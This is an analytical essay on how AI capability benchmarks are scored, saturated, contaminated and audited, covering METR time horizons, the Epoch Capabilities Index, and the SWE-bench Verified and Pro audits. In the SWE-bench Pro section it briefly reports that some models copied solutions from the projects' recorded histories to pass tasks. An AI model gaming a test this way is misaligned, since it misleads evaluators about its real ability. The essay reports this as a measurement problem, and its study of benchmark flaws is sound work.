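The word "continuous" covers four kinds of score. Partial credit rewards progress within a task, for example with a point for each requirement that a program meets. An average over many pass-or-fail tasks also moves in small steps (0.2 percentage points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified), but it stays at zero until a system finishes a whole task. An open-ended quantity, such as a program's running speed, has no fixed maximum. An inferred scale comes from a statistical model that estimates each system's position from many results. Examples are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks.

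A smooth line on a chart may be built from pass-or-fail data. METR's time horizon can rise by a few minutes at a time, but each attempt behind it is scored only as a success or a failure. If no system had ever finished a week-long task, nearly finishing one would raise a system's horizon no more than doing nothing.

### Completed steps and completed tasks

The same improvement can look large or modest depending on whether a benchmark scores whole tasks or the share of steps completed. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a system has the same independent chance of success at each. If that chance rises from 90% to 95%, the chance of completing the whole task rises from 35% to 60% (0.9<sup>10</sup> and 0.95<sup>10</sup>), while the average share of steps completed rises by only five percentage points.

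| Success per step, and average share of steps done | 10-step tasks completed | 100-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 70% | 2.8% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If tasks have 100 steps each and are scored only on full completion, a system that gets 95% of steps right would have a 74% chance of scoring zero on a benchmark of 50 such tasks. A forecaster who tracked only full completion would see almost no progress while the error rate per step fell from 50% to 5%, and then a jump to 37% of tasks completed as the error rate fell to 1%.

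Partial credit helps most when models rarely complete the whole task. On ten-step tasks, a tester would need about 55 times as many runs with pass-or-fail scoring as with partial credit to detect a rise in the success rate per step from 50% to 60%. To detect a rise from 90% to 95%, the tester would need only about a third more runs.

Real steps are rarely independent. An agent may repair an early mistake, or the mistake may spoil everything that follows. Longer tasks may contain harder steps as well as more of them. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an online post about modelling METR's results, suggests that the ideal model would include both effects, but that the data are probably too noisy to estimate them separately.

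Whether full completion or partial credit matters more depends on the milestone. For the Automated Coder, full completion matters more, because a company that has dismissed its engineers has nobody to finish the work. Software that moves customer records to a new database but loses the payment history may be worse than no software, even if it meets 19 of its 20 requirements. Partial credit better reflects practical value when a person will finish the job, or when falling short of the goal still leaves something useful, such as a program that runs 40% faster when the goal was 50%.

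Barry, a statistician who works with METR, distinguishes benchmarks whose tasks matter in themselves from those whose tasks only give evidence of a wider ability. For a task that matters in itself, such as breaking into a computer system, the important result is whether AI can do it. Partial credit may be better for the second kind of benchmark, provided it ranks systems correctly.

### OSWorld 2.0

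*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and notice an email that arrives while it is working. The original OSWorld scored each task as pass or fail, but for these longer tasks the developers check the final result against an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

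This gives each task a score between 0 and 1, from which *RSIAgent* (2026), a later study of AI agents, calculates two results:

partial score = 100 × (sum of the task scores) / (number of tasks)

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with a score of 1) / (number of tasks)

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in the original tests, with a full-completion rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI has reported a partial score of 72.6% for a different model. That is about 18 points above Opus 4.8's partial score, but anyone who compared it with the 20.6% full-completion rate would wrongly conclude that performance had more than tripled.

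The partial score is consistent with OpenAI's model having finished anywhere from 0% to 72.6% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% credit on the tasks it did not finish. If OpenAI's model did the same, it would have finished about 52% of the tasks, but that is a guess.

Even two partial scores may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* used a later release of the benchmark, ran only the 82 tasks that work offline, and scored one task that failed to start properly as a zero.

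Partial scores and completion rates can also rank models differently. GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% versus 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 completed more of the tasks (18.2% versus 13.0%). The difference in completion rates is about six tasks, so luck may explain some of it.

Partial credit was most useful on the longest tasks. No model in the developers' comparison fully completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes, but partial scores on those tasks stayed high. Across the whole benchmark, however, partial scores separated the strongest models less clearly than full-completion rates did. Claude Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5 and scored only about five points higher on partial credit, but it finished 20.6% of the tasks, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5. Many checkpoints seem easy for any strong model, so partial scores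 may rise quickly at first and then slow down when only the hardest parts remain.

Checkpoints can also give credit for the wrong work. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the grading program checked only the places along the way, it would also accept a driving route. The developers looked for such loopholes, and for checks that rejected good answers, by having people redo the tasks and by reading AI attempts.

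### Scores without a fixed maximum

RE-Bench, the set of AI research engineering tasks in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, measures open-ended quantities. It gives the starting solution a score of 0 and a reference solution a score of 1:

score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

A system can therefore score above 1 by doing better than the reference. The saturation level of 1.5 in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast means one and a half times the reference solution's improvement. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which describes benchmarks for AI that makes discoveries, uses a similar scale, where 0 is what a trivial method, such as a random guess, would achieve and 1 is the best result known to be attainable.

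The scale still depends on how the developer measures the result. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds at the start and the reference solution takes 20. If the result is the time in seconds, a system that reduces the time to 10 seconds scores 1.13, and no system can score above 1.25. If the result is the logarithm of the time, the same system scores 1.43 and there is no upper limit. The choice changes how large the latest improvement looks and whether the benchmark can saturate.

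Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends open-ended tasks because they need not saturate when AI reaches the human level. One example is AlgoTune, which measures how much AI can speed up numerical programs. Such benchmarks can distinguish between systems for longer, but they only suit work with a quantity to optimise, which much of a software engineer's job lacks.

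METR discards some of this detail when it converts RE-Bench scores into passes and failures to calculate its time horizons. METR reports that on three of the RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 25 to 50% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 86 to 100%. If Opus 4.5 had been falling just short of the pass mark, a small improvement could have produced this rise. The pass rates also don't show how far above the mark Opus 4.6 scored.

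### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR assumes that a system's chance of success *p* on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *h* and β are numbers that METR estimates for each system. This is METR's logistic model in a slightly rearranged form. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

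To find the horizon at another success rate, first rearrange the formula to get (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup> = 1/*p* − 1. Solving for *t* gives

*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

For an 80% success rate, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is therefore 3 hours if β is 1 and about 1.2 hours if β is 0.6.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
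| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.3 hours | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |

Two systems with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

METR finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single task. Until March 2026, a mistake in the calculation favoured shallow slopes. Correcting it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, although no model's task results had changed.

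The 80% horizon is more sensitive to such choices. Other reasonable curves increased it by up to 100% for recent models. In Barry's Bayesian version of METR's model, the 80% horizons of recent leading models were about twice METR's figures. Another Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data put them lower than METR did. Barry suspects his results differ from that reanalysis partly because it included tasks with estimated human times when calculating how much difficulty for AI varies among tasks of the same length.

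METR also tested how well different curves predicted results on task families that weren't used to fit them. Curves with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. If all models do share one slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon and adds no information about which models are more reliable.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of ability. Older models score near zero on the hard ones and recent models score near 100% on the easy ones, so no single benchmark shows the whole trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

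score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is higher when the benchmark's tasks are all of similar difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and model B takes only the hard one and scores 73%. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, the hard benchmark is one unit more difficult than the easy one, a difference that can be calculated only because A took both. Model B is one unit above the hard benchmark and therefore two units above model A, so the formula predicts that B would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

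Ho and colleagues applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the data. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. In the paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's published index rescales capability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

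The index doesn't have to saturate, since Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks. But a single number can misrepresent a model's software ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain and probably too high, because few models have done well on them. The index doesn't define a level for the Automated Coder, so forecasters have to decide where on the scale that milestone lies.

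### Several curves fit the same history

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability had grown by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they allowed the trend to change once, growth after the spring of 2024 was almost twice as fast as before. But their method gave false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations in which growth was steady.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight growth curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning tasks. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the next six months, added another result and repeated the process. The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description was one straight line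 for earlier models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

For each measure that accelerated, several accelerating curves predicted well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. Korenblit, a data science student, reached a similar result with METR's data. A line that bent in early 2024 and became more than seven times as steep fitted only slightly better than a single straight line.

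Curves that fit the same past scores can give very different forecasts. One of Epoch AI's eight curves was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date, while a straight line never does. The choice of curve may hardly matter for a forecast a few months ahead, but it can change the forecast date for a milestone far above present scores by years. More precise scores for existing models may not show which curve is right.

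### Whether equal steps are equal amounts of progress

Some critics object that the vertical axis on all these charts is arbitrary. Higher scores generally indicate better systems, but equal increases in score may not represent equal improvements in capability. On a benchmark with 300 problems, for example, a system that gains one new skill might solve 60 similar problems at once, raising its score by 20 percentage points.

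The distances between models on the ECI depend on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose for its simplicity. On this curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and rank the models in almost the same order, but space them differently.

Progress measured by time horizons looks different depending on whether each extra hour or each doubling counts as an equal gain in capability. If every extra hour were an equal gain, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at just under five hours, to Claude Opus 4.6, at 12, would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, which few people would accept. If every doubling is an equal gain, the same history shows fairly steady progress, and the exponential growth of the horizon is no longer evidence that capability is growing exponentially.

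The critics also argue that benchmarks change along with the models. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around 2024, just as developers were releasing models good at such work. Some of the acceleration in the ECI may therefore reflect a change in what it measures. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, and that progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

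One reply is that independent data support the time scale. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from AI results and found that it rose linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Ho and colleagues' capability scores also predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. But Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Both the ECI and METR's tasks lean towards technical work with checkable answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated measures would be.

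A more convincing reply is that forecasters can use a scale whose steps aren't equal gains in capability, as long as past progress on it has been regular enough to extrapolate. Suppose a horizon rises from 3 hours to 12 in a year, and the target is 160 hours, about a month of work. The horizon will reach the target in just under two years if it keeps quadrupling each year, but in more than 16 years if it keeps gaining nine hours a year. The long record of repeated doublings supports the first forecast, whether or not each doubling is an equal gain in capability.

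This reply makes the forecast depend on the trend continuing, and the existing data fit several trends. It also doesn't show what a given score means for the milestone. But equal score gains don't have to represent equal progress for us to recognise that AI has reached a milestone. If saturation of a benchmark reliably meant that the Automated Coder had arrived, we could recognise its arrival without knowing whether the rise from 40% to 50% was as much progress as the rise from 80% to 90%. Forecasters would need to know that only to predict the date.

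## Prestige

Prestige is the standing that makes AI developers try hard on a benchmark and publish their results. It affects measurement because a score depends on effort as well as ability. When developers ignore a benchmark, scores may be low only because nobody spent a week improving the agent's tools.

The table shows how much effort can matter. Each row compares the same model's scores on the same benchmark in two harnesses. OpenAI collected the GPT-4 results on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench. Brand and Denain collected the others on SWE-bench Verified.

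| Model | Score in the weaker harness | Score in the stronger harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% | 70.2% |

GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench in one harness and ten times as high in a stronger one. Outside programmers built many of the harnesses because they wanted a place on the benchmark's leaderboard. If the benchmark had been obscure, they might not have built the stronger harness, and 2.7% might have remained the only result.

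Developers also need to keep reporting a benchmark for years, or forecasters will have no trend to extrapolate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks. To study how benchmarks age, the paper kept only the ones of these that appeared in at least five reports.

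### Standing, quality and fame

The Center for AI Safety notes that benchmarks already in wide use are the most likely to attract more users. It advises builders to start with tasks that AI does badly, avoid human grading and report a single average score. This is good advice for attracting users, but a single average hides the separate scores that forecasters need for each important kind of work.

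A benchmark's prestige is weak evidence of its quality. Reuel and colleagues found large differences in quality even among benchmarks that developers and policymakers widely rely on. MMLU received the lowest usability score in their comparison, yet chief executives cited their companies' MMLU results to shareholders.

Even a test with a large public audience may not give forecasters comparable results. In the online discussion *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, one participant planned to judge progress almost exclusively by tests such as Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream of an AI playing a video game. Another warned that the results depend heavily on the harness and on how well the model has memorised guides to the game.

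### How prestige inflates scores

Prestige also gives developers a reason to train for the test. If a benchmark consists of Python bug fixes, a company can train its model on thousands of similar fixes. The model gets better at them but may not improve at designing software. Companies can also choose which harness to use and which results to publish. Some harnesses generate several solutions and submit the best one, which raises the score but costs more than a typical user would spend.

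A prestigious benchmark is also more exposed to contamination, because people discuss its tasks and post solutions online. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the tasks without having seen them, and remembers the answers to a share *m* of the rest. Then

score = *a* + *m*(1 − *a*)

If a model can solve 60% of the tasks (*a*) and remembers the answers to 25% of the rest (*m*), it scores 70%. If the next model can solve 62% and remembers the answers to half of the rest, it scores 81%. The score has risen by 11 points, but the ability to solve new tasks has risen by only two.

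Training aimed at a benchmark does less harm when the benchmark is representative. If the tasks closely matched an engineer's whole job, a company that trained for them would also be training its model for the job. Memorised answers still wouldn't help with an employer's new projects, which have no published solutions.

### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench came out in 2023, when AI could solve very few of its tasks. In May 2024, *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests* (Konwinski, 2024) praised it for testing a skill that AI still lacked, because this would focus research on important weaknesses. The leading system scored 12.5% at the time, and by August the best score was 20%.

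Some SWE-bench tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to ability. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one. It discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if OpenAI had removed impossible ones.

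SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model announcements. OpenAI also used it to track dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Progress later slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of the tasks:

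- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task's tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the instructions did not request. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
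- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

These percentages apply only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because its model often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those legitimately and all the other tasks were sound, the highest attainable score would be about 84%, and the best models were already within a few points of that.

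Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI's audit covered more tasks with more reviewers, so its estimate is probably better. Both estimates are far below 59.4%, but the audit still shows that three reviewers per task had missed many faults in 2024.

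OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instructions did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

To look for contamination, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out details that an uncontaminated model should not be able to produce, and another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one project's code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the task and its solution.

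Developers can fail to prevent contamination even if they try. A commenter on *Are the AI labs just cheating?* who appears to work at Google DeepMind was confident that the company was trying hard to prevent it. SWE-bench draws its tasks from popular public projects, and Django alone accounts for nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. To exclude these projects from its training data, a company would have to filter out many copies and discussions of useful code.

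OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that contamination occurred. A model that recalls a solution after persistent questioning may not recall it during an ordinary test. OpenAI reported that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but did not estimate how many points this added, so some of the six-point rise may have been real progress.

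OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Outsiders can keep testing models on it, but a slowdown in scores would be harder to interpret if developers were no longer trying their best to raise them. Changes to the test harness can also make old and new scores hard to compare. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness for the benchmark in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it retested important models and stopped showing the old results by default.

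### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes longer and more varied tasks, with requirements written by human experts. To discourage companies from training on the tasks, its builders used public code whose licences place conditions on reuse and private code from start-ups. Early top scores were about 23% on the public tasks, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. In its February tests, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro.

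The top score on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). Engineers separately reviewed the same 286 tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1% of the public set). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

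Many of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two. Other tasks had tests so limited that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers considered this the most common problem for 9.4% of the public tasks.

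The best model's score of 80.3% means that it passed about 587 tasks. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones. Limited tests were the main problem in only about 69 tasks, so they can't explain all of these passes. The model may have guessed some of the hidden requirements or known the answers. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories, which led Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI systems, to drop SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June. Restrictive licences cannot prevent such copying, but testers can delete the later history, as Epoch AI does for SWE-bench Verified.

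OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it was auditing. In the Artificial Analysis index, its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if people stopped trusting SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder also saw a possible strategic motive in the earlier withdrawal, since contamination can make rivals look better.

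These interests don't make the findings wrong. OpenAI reported contamination in its own models, criticised two benchmarks it had promoted, and gave examples of faulty tasks that others can check. Artificial Analysis had also rejected SWE-bench Pro for a separate reason. But the choice of what to audit can favour a company even if every finding is correct. The February audit examined tasks that an OpenAI model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. It was less likely to find tests that were too lenient, a problem that METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) documented by asking maintainers to review code that had passed.

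Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would make such conflicts less important. Each leaderboard would publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Competitors could then check one another's findings, and forecasters could see whether the trend holds without the faulty tasks.

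### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 language benchmarks to find out which kinds saturate. They built an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores:

*R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / √([*s*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>5</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>5</sub>)] / √*n*)

saturation index = e<sup>−*R*²</sup>

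Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> are the two scores and *n* is the number of test questions. An index near 1 means the test can hardly separate the top five models. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, which the researchers classed as high or very high saturation.

The usual formula for this uncertainty divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues used √*n* so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. If the top model scores 80% and the fifth scores 76% on 400 questions, the index is 0.91 with √*n* and 0.15 with *n*. Replacing √*n* with *n* had little effect on the order of the 60 benchmarks, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation category. The count of 29 is therefore much less reliable than the comparisons between benchmarks.

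The index also uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the maximum. If five models all scored 10%, the index would be high, even though the benchmark would be far from saturated in the sense that matters for a milestone.

Hidden test sets made no clear difference to saturation. The study included only eight benchmarks with private test data, compared with 52 public ones, so it could have missed a moderate effect. A hidden test may saturate as quickly as a public one because models really have improved. Its saturation is still better evidence of ability because the models are less likely to have seen the answers, but the index can't measure this benefit.

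Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This fits Burnham's explanation of GPQA's long life, but the groups differed in age, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of expert authorship from that of age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since more questions reduce the uncertainty in the scores.

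The study found little sign that prestige itself speeds up saturation. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older. After the researchers adjusted for age, the correlation between saturation and citations was 0.22 and could easily have been due to chance. The correlation with appearances in developers' reports was 0.05. However, the researchers chose most of the benchmarks because they were already widely used or cited, so the results reveal little about how well-known benchmarks differ from obscure ones.

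Akhtar and colleagues recommend replacing tasks periodically and rotating hidden ones. The Center for AI Safety warns against frequent updates because they make scores hard to compare over time. Benchmark builders can reduce this conflict by running several models on both the old and new tasks so forecasters can connect the two series of scores, though the extra runs add expense.

### The defence of competition

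Moritz Hardt, a machine learning researcher, accepts most criticisms of benchmarks but argues that competition on them has driven real progress. Writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he cites ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Developers competed on it for nearly a decade, and it supported the main advances in image recognition during the 2010s.

Studies of these models found that their accuracy often changed on a new set of images, even a similar one, but their ranking usually stayed the same. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The ranking was the same, which suggests that years of competition had taught developers more than how to exploit quirks of ImageNet.

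This is good evidence that a prestigious benchmark can guide researchers toward better methods. It is weaker evidence about language models, as Hardt acknowledges. ImageNot controlled what data each model was trained on, but companies train language models on different and largely undisclosed data. A worse model may rank higher because it was trained on more material resembling the test. Rankings that combine many tasks are also less stable, and adding a weak model can change the order of the leaders. Replacing a single test changed the order of models in Artificial Analysis's index.

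Even stable rankings would not be enough for a forecaster, because a claim that saturation marks a milestone depends on absolute scores, which often fail to carry over to new data.

Hardt suggests training every model on the same practice tasks before testing it, to correct for unequal preparation. This could make rankings fairer without retraining each model from scratch. But outsiders often can't train the leading companies' models, and long software projects would be expensive to use for practice. The corrected score would also measure what a model can do after specific preparation, whereas an employer may need it to handle an unfamiliar project straight away.

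## Why benchmark quality tends to fall as tasks get longer

As AI systems improve, benchmark builders need longer tasks to tell the best systems apart, and longer tasks tend to make a benchmark worse on all six criteria. In early 2026, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion argued that fixed benchmarks were running out. The best models could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks in METR's suite, and replacements were becoming more expensive to create and grade. When someone asked METR's staff in another online discussion how hard it is to design new tasks, one person replied with a prediction that tasks would become exponentially harder to build and baseline while their validity fell, until the time horizon was no longer worth maintaining in its original form.

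The argument has a premise for each criterion, and the evidence for some premises is much better than for others.

| Criterion | Premise | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Long tasks cost more to write, run and grade | Good for timing people, mixed for writing tasks |
| Human baselines | Builders time fewer people on long tasks | Measured in METR's suite |
| Test-retest reliability | Benchmarks have fewer long tasks, so scores are noisier | Follows from statistics if budgets are limited, and visible in METR's results |
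| Representativeness | Self-contained long tasks are unlike real long work | A gap exists, but nobody has measured how it changes with length |
| Continuous scoring | Pass-or-fail scoring wastes more information | Follows from arithmetic, but the size of the loss is uncertain |
| Prestige | Developers run and report costly tests less often | Plausible, with an important counterexample |

### Writing, running and grading long tasks

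One person who wrote a task for HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, disputes that writing is the expensive part. In an online exchange about why METR had not built more long tasks, this contributor reported making a task that takes about 20 hours to complete in less than 20 hours, with most of the effort going into METR's required format and managing a playtester. The contributor thought many amateur game designers would gladly do such work for a couple of thousand dollars a task.

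*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, apparently by the same person, explains that none of METR's baseliners completed the task. METR therefore estimated its length mainly from the hours the playtester reported, and paid both the contributor and the playtester more if those hours were higher. The contributor reported honestly and trusted the playtester, but disliked the incentive. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

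So the task was easy to write but hard to time. It is only one task, and a 160-hour project may be much harder to design. But a longer task needn't take proportionally more effort to write, since a request to rebuild a large program can be as short as a request to rebuild a small one. One of the METR paper's authors replied that creating high-quality tasks from scratch is very expensive, and that METR had made as few as it could while keeping its error bars acceptable. METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining.

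The cost of running a benchmark depends on how much the AI reads and writes. Lifland and Jurkovic calculated that AI was about five times as fast as people on METR's tasks. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a model would take 32 hours to do a task that takes a person 160. Grading need not cost much more if a program does it, but a human reviewer would have to read work that would take a person weeks to produce.

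### The arithmetic of timing people

Timing people on the tasks is the cost most closely tied to task length. The table shows the hours of successful work needed for two baselines on each of 50 tasks, and the cost at $100 an hour, the basic rate METR has advertised. The last two columns show how many tasks a builder could time with a fixed 3,200 hours, and the 95% margin of error on the score of a system that passes half of them.

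| Task length | Hours for 50 tasks | Cost at $100 an hour | Tasks for 3,200 hours | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | $10,000 | 1,600 | ±2.5 |
| 8 hours | 800 | $80,000 | 200 | ±7 |
| 32 hours | 3,200 | $320,000 | 50 | ±14 |
| 160 hours | 16,000 | $1.6 million | 10 | ±31 |

The METR researcher who wrote about running out of benchmarks estimated that the 32-hour row would cost more than $1 million. Failed attempts could explain much of the difference. On METR's longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. If failures take as long as successes, 3,200 hours of successful work require about 6,200 paid hours, which would cost about $1 million at $160 an hour. METR's bonuses can raise pay above that rate.

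Lee calculates that one baseline of a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour. An AI company could easily afford such sums, but Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to quit their jobs to spend several weeks on a task.

METR's experience fits the pattern of benchmark quality falling as tasks get longer. When it expanded its suite, the share of its eight-hour-plus tasks that had measured human times fell from 43% to 16%. This evidence comes from one organisation, but no other has timed people on so many long software tasks.

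Missing baselines may not affect the trend much. The HCAST contributor repeated METR's analysis using only tasks with baselines, and the projected date for month-long tasks hardly changed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for failed attempts, small numbers of timings and estimated task lengths, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

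The horizons were less robust than the growth rate. Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Missing baselines are therefore a bigger problem for a forecaster who needs to know whether AI can do a month of work than for one who only needs the growth rate.

Even the estimated growth rate may become less reliable. The HCAST contributor suggested that estimated task lengths had little effect because most of the tasks with estimated lengths were too hard for any AI at the time, but errors in those lengths start to matter once models begin to pass the tasks. A main author of METR's paper, writing for METR, reports a colleague's warning that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler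 also could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more capable people, which would make hard tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

### The shortage of long tasks in METR's suite

With only ten tasks and a 50% pass rate, the margin of error is ±31 points, a range of 19% to 81%. Even on the same ten tasks, if a system had a 90% chance of passing some and a 10% chance of passing the others, its score would vary by about ±19 points between runs.

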